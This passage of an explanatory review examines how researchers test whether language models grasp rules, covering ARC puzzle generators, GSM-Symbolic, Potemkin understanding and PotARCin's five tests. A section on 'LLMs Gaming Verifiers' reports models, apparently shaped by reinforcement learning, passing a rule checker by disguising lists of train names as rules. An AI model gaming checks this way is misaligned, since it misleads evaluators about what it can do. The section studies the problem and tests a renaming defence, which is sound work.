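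Someone also has to check the generated puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues reviewed all 1,600 of theirs and found that 6.2% of the first versions had an inconsistent rule or ambiguous demonstrations. Lehmann, Khushbakht and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-TGI*, describe a further automatic check that flags puzzles whose output is always the same or identical to the input. They keep flagged puzzles only if that is the intended rule.

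### How far new cases may stray

A new case can be valid under the intended rule and still be unfair if the demonstrations don't show how to handle it. In RE-ARC, Hodel removed limits that the rule did not seem to need, so grids may be larger and contain more objects or colours than in the original puzzle. Moffitt took the opposite approach in ARC-GEN and tried to keep the new examples as similar as possible to the originals.

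Beger and colleagues compare ARC-GEN and RE-ARC on puzzle a85d4709. Every demonstration grid is three cells by three, and each row has one grey cell whose position determines the colour of the whole row. ARC-GEN keeps this layout. RE-ARC allows wider grids, divides each row into three regions, and chooses the colour by which region contains the cell that differs from the rest.

Suppose a model's program returns one colour for the first column, a second for the second column and a third for the third. On a row nine cells wide with the odd cell in the second column, it returns the second colour. RE-ARC's verifier returns the first colour, because the second cell lies in the left-hand region. Both rules fit the demonstrations, and a solver who has only seen rows of three cells has no reason to think about regions.

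When Beger and colleagues tested the models' programs on RE-ARC's cases, accuracy fell to roughly 3%. Programs that implement the intended rules can score about as low, so this result doesn't prove that the models never found the rules. Moffitt had already run a similar test on correct programs from BARC, another project that generates ARC puzzles. The programs covered 108 of the 400 puzzles. They passed RE-ARC's cases on 4 of the 108 (3.7%) and ARC-GEN's cases on all 108.

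A score of 3% is therefore about what we'd expect from programs that carry out the original rules correctly. The two figures cover different numbers of puzzles, so the match is only rough. Both figures may also understate how well the programs work, because the scoring is strict. If one wrong grid fails a program, a program that gets 95% of the wider cases right will get all 50 in a test right only 8% of the time.

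Hodel hoped that most people who knew only the original examples could solve any generated one within three guesses, but doesn't guarantee it. Even people who could do so would have an advantage over the programs, because a person sees the nine-cell row before answering and can work out how the rule might extend to it, while a finished program can't adapt. A tester who wants to use such wide cases should let the model revise its program after seeing one, or include a wide grid in the demonstrations.

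Lehmann and colleagues take the second option, using generators that produce new demonstrations along with each new test grid. They forbid colours and shapes that appear only in the test, and the demonstrations together must show every variation the solver needs. In one puzzle, objects three cells wide follow a different rule from objects five cells wide, so every version includes at least one demonstration of each.

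New cases are also useful when the model writes grids instead of a program, but the results are harder to interpret. Mondorf and colleagues gave models three demonstrations and ten test grids per puzzle. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of puzzles and all ten in 23%. Its average accuracy was 63%. If it had had that same chance of solving every grid, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of puzzles, so it must be far more reliable on some puzzles than on others.

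Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop from 93% to 23%. A model that knows a rule but has a 10% chance of miscopying each grid would get all ten right only 35% of the time. Three demonstrations may also be too few for some systems. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network only on the demonstrations, and it solved all ten grids in 2% of puzzles. With 24 demonstrations per puzzle, it did so in 58%.

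### A checker that accepts a list of labels

New cases matter most when the model could pass the old ones without a rule. For example, a program can store the demonstrations' outputs and return them. Moffitt expected some entrants in the shortest-program contest to submit such programs, so the contest tested every entry on hundreds of new examples per puzzle.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found language models doing much the same thing. Their tasks describe trains and the cars they pull. Some trains are eastbound and the rest westbound, and the model must write a short logical rule that explains which are which. The usual checker applies the rule to the trains in the task and accepts it if it labels every train correctly.

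In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. A good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". But the usual checker also accepts "train0 is eastbound", because it labels both trains correctly, even though it only repeats part of the question.

Helff and colleagues catch such answers by renaming the objects after the model has replied. The trains become t1 and t2 and their cars c1 and c2, but the colours stay the same. The checker then applies the model's original answer to the renamed task.

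| Model's answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train is eastbound if it has a red car | Accepted | Accepted |
| train0 is eastbound | Accepted | Rejected |
| A train is eastbound if it has car0 | Accepted | Rejected |

The first answer mentions no names, so it treats t1 the same way it treated train0. The other two refer to objects that no longer exist, and they don't label t1 eastbound. The model never sees the new names, unlike in tests that change the symbols in its input.

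This failure is less excusable than sorting a list when the demonstrations allow it, because the task asks for a rule that captures a pattern in the trains' attributes, and a list of names doesn't do that. Some models listed the names openly, while others put the list in the form of a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or …". Helff and colleagues suspect that training may have encouraged models to conceal the shortcut, but a simpler explanation is that the task required an answer in rule form.

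Each model was tested on 1,000 tasks across 20 levels of difficulty. The table covers the 250 hardest. Its last column gives the score that the usual checker would have reported, which counts shortcuts as well as genuine solutions.

| Model | Accepted after renaming | Shortcuts | Score from the usual checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
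| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 1% |

With the usual checker, GPT-5-nano would have ranked first by a wide margin, although it found a real rule in only 3% of these tasks.

Over all 1,000 tasks, GPT-5-mini took 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort (the counts by difficulty add up to 83). Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use some of the extra computation to find ways around the checker. Still, high effort added more real solutions than shortcuts. The share of tasks that GPT-5-mini solved with a real rule rose from about 55% at low effort to 80% at high effort, a gain of roughly 250 tasks.

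Every model that took shortcuts had probably gone through reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, in which an automatic checker scores answers and training favours the ones it accepts. The models without this training, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral family, took no shortcuts. GPT-4o failed almost all the hard tasks and still never listed the labels, so lack of opportunity doesn't explain the difference.

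But this kind of training doesn't always lead to shortcuts. Olmo-3 7B and Olmo-3 32B also received it and took no shortcuts, while Olmo-3.1 32B, which trained for longer, took 13. Helff and colleagues also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, since they had no access to the details.

Their training experiment gives more direct evidence. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model on the train tasks for about 500 steps, rewarding one with scores from the usual checker and the other with scores from the checker that renames objects. The first copy's scores on the two checkers rose together until about step 250 and then separated, and by the end its score on the usual checker was about 3.5 points higher on a ten-point scale. For the second copy, the gap stayed near zero throughout. Since the copies differed only in the checker, the usual checker almost certainly caused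 the first copy's shortcuts, but we can't tell from one small model and one run per checker how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. In the red-car task, "a train is eastbound if it has no blue car" passes both checks, though it may not be the rule the author intended. A model could also pass by describing each eastbound train's particular combination of colours and lengths, which effectively lists the trains. Testing the rule on new trains would expose both answers. All this evidence comes from one family of tasks, so we don't know how common such shortcuts are in other kinds of rule-finding.

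### Word problems with new numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried fresh cases on school mathematics in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 word problems from the popular test GSM8K into templates. Each template has blanks for the names and numbers, plus conditions such as "the total must divide evenly". It works as both a generator and a verifier, because it produces new versions of a problem and calculates their answers. The researchers made 50 versions of each problem, or 5,000 in all.

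They checked that each template gave the original answer when filled with the original numbers, and read ten random versions of each. After testing the models, they reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. *ReasonAgain* (2024) also evaluated reasoning, using symbolic programs extracted from mathematics problems.

Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models had seen some originals in training and were copying patterns of reasoning instead of reasoning logically. They also pointed to the variation between the 50 sets of 100 questions. Gemma2-9B's scores on its best and worst sets differed by more than 12 percentage points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15.

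That variation is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of four points, and its best and worst scores across 50 such sets will typically differ by about 18 points. Differences in difficulty between questions would narrow that range somewhat. A gap of 12 or 15 points shows that a model makes mistakes, but chance could produce it even if the model's error rate were the same on every set.

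Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models. Fifty versions of one problem aren't 50 independent pieces of evidence, so their analysis gave each problem its own level of difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = problem's difficulty + effect of being a new version + effect of number size

Without the last term, the new versions made a statistically significant difference for 8 of the 20 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to keep the ranges close to the originals. Once Długosz and colleagues accounted for number size, only about four of the eight differences remained significant.

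The other models may still have been affected, because with only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach significance. Chance alone would also be expected to produce only one significant result among 20 models, far fewer than the eight found. But the retest undermines the broad claim that falling scores show an inability to reason, because larger numbers make the arithmetic harder without changing the method.

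Długosz and colleagues also had the eight affected models write Python functions, so that a computer did the arithmetic. The difference remained significant for one model with the simpler of two code formats, and for none with the other. But just rewording the worked examples in the prompt removed the significant difference for six of the eight models, so the code results don't prove that arithmetic was the cause.

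These models were all from 2024 or earlier. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested newer models, all of which also did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. If larger numbers explain part of the original drop, they could explain part of this one too. A test builder who wants to know whether a model has learned the method should match the size of the numbers, or ask for a formula and let a computer evaluate it.

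### Letting the model choose the cases

In all these tests, someone other than the model picks the new cases. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) lets the model pick them, in a game based on a 1960 psychology experiment. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind them by proposing other triples. The rule was "any increasing sequence", but many people guessed "even numbers increasing by two" and tried triples such as 8, 10, 12, which always fitted the rule and so never showed that their guess was too narrow.

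The new version uses categories of things. If the hidden rule is "animals", a model might be given a bat, a seabird and a small primate. It can propose other triples and is told whether they fit, and it has up to 20 turns to find the rule. If its guess is "vertebrates", it can test whether the rule is broader by proposing an ant, a snail and a spider, but not by proposing three more vertebrates, which fit both rules.

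The best of 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75% of 100 games, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68%. GPT-5-nano found it in 12%. Models that more often proposed examples they expected to fit had lower success rates (correlation −0.78).

Bertolazzi and colleagues built the games so that the first guess would usually be too narrow, which favours players who test cases outside their guess. When a guess is too broad, players need to test cases inside it. If a model guesses "animals" and the rule is "vertebrates", it has to propose animals until one is rejected. The correlation therefore doesn't show that trying to disprove a guess is always better.

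Each model also judged its own proposals, in separate requests, and sometimes made mistakes. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that these mistakes had little effect on success, but they checked only one proposal and one final guess per game. If a judge is right 90% of the time, about two-thirds of games with ten judgements will contain an error, and their check would have missed most of those errors. Using a rule with a verifier program avoids the problem, because the program can judge every proposal.

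The same format would suit the number-list rule. The model could submit any list and get the verifier's output before writing its program. To test whether the rule is sorting, it could submit [5,9,2]. The verifier would return [5,2,9], which rules out sorting. If the model never submitted a list that could rule out sorting, the demonstrations would no longer be solely to blame for a wrong program.

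## Testing several uses of the same rule

A correct program shows that a model can express a rule precisely enough for a computer to follow it. Someone who has grasped a rule should also be able to spot an output that breaks it, invent a new example and repair a faulty one. A tester can ask for all of these and credit the model with grasping the rule only if it passes every test. Full-task accuracy is the share of rules for which a model passes every test.

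### When an exam made for people is a fair test of a model

The idea comes from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), which begins with the question of why people trust exams. An exam covers only a tiny part of its subject, but it works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and a good exam has questions that catch each misunderstanding. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

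They describe a way of understanding a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct function is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of functions that people might actually hold. A keystone set *S* is a smallest set of questions that nobody with a misunderstanding can answer correctly throughout:

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

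Suppose a rule moves the largest number in a list to the end, and people misread its demonstrations in only two ways, as sorting or as moving numbers above 7 to the end. The lists [5,9,2] and [2,6,3] are then a keystone set, because sorting fails on the first and moving numbers above 7 fails on the second. But a model could follow the intended rule everywhere except on [7,1,4] and still pass both. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term Potemkin understanding for cases like this, where a model answers every keystone question correctly without having the correct interpretation.

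They conclude that exams made for people are valid tests of models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do. This condition is stronger than necessary. A model that reversed every list would have misunderstood the rule in a way that few people would, but it would still fail on both lists. An exam is valid as long as no misunderstanding that models actually have would lead them to answer every question correctly. The warning still matters in practice, because an exam designed around people's mistakes may miss mistakes that only models make.

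The framework also does not account for slips. Each *f* gives a fixed label to each text, so a person who understands haikus but miscounts one syllable no longer matches *f*\*. Any experiment based on it has to separate such slips from misunderstandings.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Each model first had to define the concept, and a correct definition counted as initial evidence that it understood. The model then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, write an example under constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The constraints might be to write about friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity".

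The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time (about 211 of 224 cases). After a correct definition, they still misjudged about 27% of the examples on average and failed 40% of both the writing and the editing tasks. The average "potemkin rate" was therefore 0.40 for writing and for editing examples, but 0.55 for judging them, because that rate doubles the share of wrong answers so that guessing scores 1.

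Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the rate for judging examples. Gemini 2.0 got every one of its game theory examples wrong, and its reported rate was 1.00, so that rate can't have been doubled. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger, but it reprints all of them at half size, including those that were never doubled.

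A better objection, and the critique's main one, is that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition is not a keystone even for people. Without results from people on the same tasks, we can't tell how unusual the models' failures are. The critique's guess is that people would fail less than 20% to 30% of the time, and it accepts the models' results as some evidence that they generalise badly.

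Mancoridis and colleagues respond to a similar worry by giving examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. In their main example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't. They call this combination "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give", which seems too strong, since people also write lines that don't rhyme and notice when they reread them. A few chosen examples also can't show how often people would fail.

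They also tried a stricter keystone, which required a model to define the concept and judge some examples correctly. The model counted as understanding the concept if it then answered ten more questions correctly. The stricter keystone helped only modestly, but the ten-question test is demanding because a single wrong answer is enough to fail it.

Failure rates varied greatly with the task. DeepSeek-R1 misjudged only 9% of the game theory examples but failed on 63% of those it had to write. Some prompts asked for a table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. A model can know what Pareto optimality is and still fail to build such a table. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on psychological biases. It made no mistakes in writing or editing examples but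 misjudged 31% of the posts it was given from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The correct label for each post was the majority view of three psychologists, and a reasonable reader could disagree with some of these labels.

The constraints are an example of what *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) calls "auxiliary factors", which are unrelated to the ability being tested. The 40% figure therefore includes both failures to understand a concept and failures to meet the constraints.

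Mancoridis and colleagues also ran a test that needs no human labels. Each model wrote five examples and five non-examples of every concept, then judged in separate requests whether each one was an example. The judgment disagreed with what the model had set out to write in 1.5% of cases for o3-mini and 32% for GPT-4o. These are the raw rates, before the doubling used in the paper's scores.

In a further test, a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote five related questions. It answered each one, wrote a subtly wrong version of each answer, and graded both versions. The grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call the resulting rate a lower bound on misunderstanding. They reason that an unexpected grade shows a misunderstanding in either the answer or the grading, while some wrong answers pass unnoticed. But an arithmetic error also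 produces an unexpected grade. So does an untidy explanation, because the grading prompt required completely correct reasoning.

The two tests don't seem to measure a single underlying incoherence. The model most consistent about its own examples, o3-mini, had more disagreements on the exam questions (33%) than GPT-4o (23%), and the correlation between the two tests across the nine models is about −0.5. Nine models are too few to establish a trend.

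### PotARCin's five tests

Beger and colleagues adapted this approach to ARC in PotARCin. A model has to infer an ARC rule from demonstrations, so it can't recite a textbook definition. Each test starts a new conversation and shows the model the demonstrations again. The table below gives a number-list version of each test and the result for a model that sorts.

| Test | What the model must do | Number-list version | A model that sorts |
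|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write the rule as a program | Write a program that works on any list | Fails, because half of all three-number lists come out wrong |
| Classification | Label five pairs as valid or invalid | Is [5,9,2] to [2,5,9] valid? | Answers "valid" and fails |
| Generation | Invent a valid pair | Give a new input and its output | Can pass with [4,7,6] to [4,6,7] |
| Editing | Repair a corrupted pair | Repair [2,7,4] to [2,4,6] | Can pass by changing the 6 to a 7 |
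| Inversion | Give an input for a known output | Which list becomes [5,2,9]? | Fails, because no list sorts to [5,2,9] |

The generators described above supply the new cases, and the verifiers check the answers. In the classification test, all five labels must be right.

Classification and editing need pairs that are wrong but plausible. Beger and colleagues made them in five ways and used the verifier to confirm that each pair broke the rule. The last two columns of the next table show how often the five models accepted these pairs as valid, from the best model to the worst.

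| Corruption | How to make it | Example for the input [5,9,2] | Accepted, public puzzles | Accepted, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance mismatch | Attach the output of another input | [5,4,9] | 2–18% | 3–24% |
| Retrieval | Take a pair from a puzzle with a similar rule | [2,9,5], from "reverse the list" | 2–40% | 0–31% |
| Human error | Use a wrong answer that a person gave or designed | [2,5,9] | 8–31% | 47–71% |
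| Corrupted verifier | Remove a step from the verifier program | [5,2] | 2–27% | 0–23% |
| Colour flip | Recolour a cell and the matching cells joined to it | [5,2,8] | 3–40% | 0–50% |

Some of the ranges for new puzzles are rough, and the range for colour flips is based on only 14 pairs per model. The editing test uses only human errors, corrupted verifiers and colour flips.

Human errors were generally the hardest to reject, probably because many come from applying a related rule. They are therefore useful for testing whether a model has found the exact rule, but their labels are also the most disputable, since a related rule such as sorting may fit the demonstrations too. On the new puzzles, even GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of the human errors. If its mistakes were independent, those on human errors alone would have kept its pass rate on the five-label test under about 48%; its actual pass rate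 was 36%.

### Guards against copied answers

The generation test is the best protected against copying. The prompt forbids copying a demonstration and requires the input and output to differ, and the scoring requires answers to differ somewhat from the demonstrations. Beger and colleagues also discarded answers that exactly matched one of about 250 stored pairs for each public puzzle, which lowered the models' accuracy by 3.4 to 7.6 percentage points. The models may have seen those pairs in training, but some matches could be coincidences, because simple rules have few simple examples.

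For editing, the repaired pair must stay close to the corrupted one. The scorer places the old and new grids in the smallest box that holds both and calculates

distance = number of cells that differ / number of cells in the box

The distance can't exceed 0.70 for either the input or the output, a limit loose enough for the scorer to accept a copied demonstration as a repair. If the corrupted pair is [5,9,2] to [2,5,9] and the model returns the demonstration [3,9,4] to [3,4,9], two of the three numbers differ on each side, so the distance is 0.67 and the answer passes. With coloured grids, a copied demonstration could easily pass when both pairs have the same size and a mostly black background.

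Neither the editing prompt nor the scoring that Beger and colleagues describe rules out copying a demonstration. We don't know whether any model did so. A test builder can measure the risk by submitting every demonstration as the answer to every editing question, and can remove it by rejecting answers that match a demonstration. As described above, inversion has a similar weakness, because for many rules the model can return the output it was shown.

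### Scores on one test and on all five

Beger and colleagues ran five models twice on the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. The figures below are percentages. Output accuracy comes from one attempt at the usual test grid, which is not one of the five tests.

| Model | Output accuracy | Definition | Classification | Generation | Editing | Inversion | Full-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
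| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 88.0 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 58.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 66.8 | 71.5 | 78.9 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 83.8 | 77.2 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 46.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 56.6 | 42.4 | 64.6 | 68.6 | 76.6 | 20.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 64.5 | 63.5 | 71.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 38.6 |

Full-task accuracy was 25 to 52 points below output accuracy. Gemini and Claude were less than two points apart in output accuracy but more than 20 points apart in full-task accuracy, which covers all five tests. Kimi had the lowest output accuracy, but its full-task accuracy was nearly double MiniMax's and about the same as Claude's.

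Always answering "invalid" would pass 19.1% of the classification tests on these puzzles, and every model did much better. MiniMax's 42.4% is still weak, and it trailed Kimi most on classification.

Kimi's output accuracy probably understates how often it grasped the rule. The other four models scored 10 to 21 points lower on writing correct programs than on producing correct output grids, as we'd expect, because a program has to work on about 300 further inputs. Kimi wrote correct programs slightly more often than it produced correct grids, so some of its wrong grids look like false fails, where it had grasped the rule but still got the grid wrong.

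The scores were much lower on 50 new puzzles that Beger and colleagues made by hand.

| Model | Output accuracy | Definition | Full-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 25% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 14% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 24% | 6% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17% | 10% | 2% |

The low scores in the last column don't reliably rank the models. Claude passed eight of 100 evaluations, and Beger and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 15%, which overlaps the interval for every other model. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the 100 evaluations cover only 50 puzzles, each run twice.

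Gemini got 45% of the output grids right but only 12% of the programs. Perhaps it got many of the grids right without grasping the rule, or perhaps it knew rules that it couldn't turn into code that handled every case. Running the failed programs on the original test input would help to distinguish these explanations. A program that gets that grid right but fails on others contains a narrower rule than the intended one, while a program that gets it wrong can't explain how Gemini got it right.

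### How much of the drop comes from counting five passes

Any score falls when a model has to pass five tests instead of one. Beger and colleagues therefore report an independence baseline, which is the score to expect if passing one test had no bearing on passing another. It is the product of the five separate accuracies. For GPT-5.4 it is

0.736 × 0.838 × 0.772 × 0.840 × 0.851 = 0.340

GPT-5.4's actual full-task accuracy was 46.6%. Every model did better than its baseline, by 7 to 19 points on the public puzzles, because passes tend to fall on the same easy puzzles.

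Full-task accuracy also can't exceed the lowest of the five accuracies. A model would reach that limit if it failed the weakest test on every puzzle where it failed any other test. This would happen if it passed all five tests whenever it found the rule and failed all five whenever it didn't.

| Model | Independence baseline | Full-task accuracy | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.0% | 58.2% | 75.9% |
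| GPT-5.4 | 34.0% | 46.6% | 73.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.1% | 38.6% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 37.6% | 66.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 8.1% | 20.6% | 42.4% |

The results lie between a fifth and a half of the way from the baseline to the limit. So a single ability that the model either has or lacks can't explain them, and many failures are specific to one test or one attempt.

Beger and colleagues tested whether five different tests reveal more than five repetitions of one test. They took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and ran each test ten more times. Running each of the five tests once exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for running a single typical test five times. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03), and they present it as the main practical argument for testing several uses of a rule.

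But the comparison would favour a mixture even if the tests differed only in how error-prone they were. Let *a*₁, …, *a*₅ be a model's chances of passing the five tests on one puzzle, and suppose the attempts are independent. Its chance of passing one of each is

*a*₁ × *a*₂ × *a*₃ × *a*₄ × *a*₅

Its chance of passing the same test five times, averaged over the tests, is

(*a*₁⁵ + *a*₂⁵ + *a*₃⁵ + *a*₄⁵ + *a*₅⁵) / 5

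The average is never smaller than the product, because an arithmetic mean is never smaller than a geometric mean, and the two are equal only when all five chances are the same. For example, if the model always passes four tests and fails the fifth half the time, the mixture exposes a failure in 50% of trials, while repeating a single test five times exposes one in 19%, averaged over the five tests. Repeating only the fifth test would expose a failure in 97% of trials.

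Something like this seems to have happened. Generation was the most erratic test, and repeating it exposed more failures than the mixture did. When Beger and colleagues left it out, the difference shrank to 15.0% against 14.4%. A tester who doesn't know in advance which test will be hardest for a model should still use a mixture. But the experiment gives little evidence that different tests reveal different kinds of misunderstanding.

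In a related experiment, GPT-5.4 answered ten new sets of questions about each of the 20 puzzles. Beger and colleagues kept its original programs, so each set required four new answers. GPT-5.4 failed at least once on 15 of the puzzles, but a solver who knew every rule and slipped on 3% of answers would do so on about 14, given 40 answers per puzzle. GPT-5.4 got about 10% of the answers wrong, which is a lot for rules on which it had already passed five tests. Some decline from its earlier perfect score is to be expected, because choosing puzzles the model had just passed makes it more likely that some of those passes were lucky.

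### Whether models contradict the rules they have written

Beger and colleagues make the stronger claim that models "frequently contradict a rule they have correctly formalized". When a model wrote a correct program, they compared that program with the model's answers to the classification, generation and inversion tests. On the public puzzles, the program agreed with 99.1% of the right answers but only 21.1% of the wrong ones.

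The 21.1% figure can't support that conclusion. A fully correct program gives the same result as the verifier on every input, so it must reject every answer the verifier rejects. Suppose a model writes a correct program for the number-list rule and then wrongly labels the change from [5,9,2] to [2,5,9] as valid. The program turns [5,9,2] into [5,2,9], so it disagrees with the label. If every program were correct, the agreement on wrong classifications would be 0%, even for a model that rarely made mistakes.

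Agreement was above zero mainly because a program had to pass only the demonstrations and the original test input to count as correct. Some of these programs deviate from the intended rule on other inputs, and the model's wrong answers sometimes deviated in the same way. GPT-5.4 gave 80 wrong inversions alongside a "correct" program, but 52 of them were right according to that program, so they are signs of consistency rather than contradiction.

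A more useful figure is how often a model makes a mistake when it has written a correct program, which can be calculated from the counts that Beger and colleagues publish. GPT-5.4 got 90 of 3,185 classification judgments wrong (about 3%), along with 113 of 639 generated pairs (18%) and 80 of 639 inversions (13%). Each cell below gives the share of answers that were wrong, then the share that were wrong and also disagreed with the model's own program.

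| Model | Classification judgments | Generated pairs | Inversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% / 2% | 18% / 12% | 13% / 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5% / 4% | 7% / 4% | 9% / 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% / 6% | 17% / 12% | 8% / 6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7% / 7% | 18% / 10% | 7% / 4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 17% / 16% | 22% / 14% | 14% / 8% |

"Frequently" is a fair description of MiniMax's classifications and of several models' generated pairs, but not of GPT-5.4's classifications or Gemini's inversions.

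Small error rates add up over a set of tests. At an error rate of 3% per judgment, GPT-5.4 would fail about 13% of the classification tests, because each has five judgments. GPT-5.4 passed the other four tests on 63% of the puzzles for which its program passed every check, including the generated inputs. The figure was 73% for Gemini, 60% for Kimi, 56% for Claude and 36% for MiniMax.

Even a real disagreement between a program and an answer may not mean that the model had a rule in mind and broke it. The models wrote the program in one conversation and answered the other questions in new ones, where they had to infer the rule again without seeing the program. They may have found the intended rule once and a different rule the next time. Full-task passes were similarly unstable between runs. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 in both. Kimi passed 162 and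 147, with 102 in both.

Showing the model its own correct program before the other tests would distinguish between the two explanations. If the errors disappeared, the model had been failing to find the rule again. Any that remained would be failures to use a rule it had been given, which is much closer to what Mancoridis and colleagues mean by Potemkin understanding.

### The missing human comparison

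The approach assumes that a person who understands a rule would pass all five tests, but nobody has measured this. Beger et al. showed each new puzzle to colleagues who hadn't written it, usually two or three, and kept it if at least one produced the right output grid. They allowed several attempts and didn't record solving times. These checks didn't test how well people would classify, generate, edit or invert, and most people couldn't take the definition test because it requires Python.

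People who could describe the rule in words would surely do better than 8% on the new puzzles, but they would also make slips. A person who is right 95% of the time on each of five tests passes all five only 77% of the time if the slips are independent, and the classification test alone requires five correct judgments. A fair comparison needs to include how often people pass every test when they demonstrably know the rule, for example because the tester has explained it to them.

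The settings may also have lowered the models' scores. To save money, Beger and colleagues generally used low reasoning effort, though they gave Claude a thinking budget of 120,000 tokens. Without that budget, Claude's full-task accuracy on the public puzzles fell from 37.6% to 21.8%, and its accuracy on each of the five tests fell by 10 to 23 points. More thinking might therefore have raised the other models' scores. Claude led on the new puzzles, but it used roughly twice as many tokens there as Gemini or GPT-5.4, so the models weren't compared at equal effort.

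Other features of the test make the scores too high. The 400 puzzles are public, and developers have reportedly trained some models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on them. Models also tended to give the simplest valid answer when a question allowed many. A model asked to invent a pair for the number-list rule could offer [2,1] to [1,2], which is correct under both the intended rule and sorting, so it would pass without showing which rule it had found.

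A test author can prevent this by fixing part of the answer. Suppose the model must invent a list of three different numbers from 1 to 9 that begins with 9 and 8. The correct output then begins with 8, but a model that sorts the list will put the third number first and fail, whichever number it chose. Inversion questions can use outputs that a known shortcut could never produce, such as [5,2,9] for sorting. Both changes test the difference between the rules while adding almost no work, unlike a requirement to include dialogue and the word "gravity".

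## Checking that the output changes as the input does

In a relation check, the tester changes an input in a known way, gets the model's output for both versions, and checks whether the outputs differ as the change requires. Unlike most of the checks so far, this needs no reference answer, verifier or human grader.

If a rule moves the largest number in a list to the end, a tester who doesn't have the right output for [2,6,3] still knows how that output should respond to certain changes in the input. If every number in the input rises by 2, every number in the output should too. If the two smaller numbers trade places in the input, they should trade places in the output. If only the largest number moves, the output should stay the same. The table compares each system's output for [2,6,3] with its output for a changed list.

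| System | Output for [2,6,3] | Add 2 to each: [4,8,5] | Swap the smaller two: [3,6,2] | Put the largest first: [6,2,3] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | [2,3,6] | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sort ascending | [2,3,6] | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Move numbers above 7 to the end | [2,6,3] | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Copy the input | [2,6,3] | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Always answer [2,3,6] | [2,3,6] | Fail | Fail | Pass |
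| Move the largest number to the front | [6,2,3] | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Sorting gives the right output for [2,6,3] but the same output for [3,6,2], so swapping the 2 and the 3 shows that a system that only sorts the list is not following the rule. The system in the last row passes all three checks even though it gets every list wrong.

Software engineers have used this method, called metamorphic testing, since 1998, mainly for programs whose correct output is unknown or hard to determine. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 relations for language tasks from 44 papers. Each relation specifies how the output should respond to a change in the input. The most common kind requires the output to stay the same, for example when the tester paraphrases a text. Their open-source tool, described in *LLMORPH*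 (2026), implements 36 of the 191 relations.

### How DEVAL defines and scores a relation

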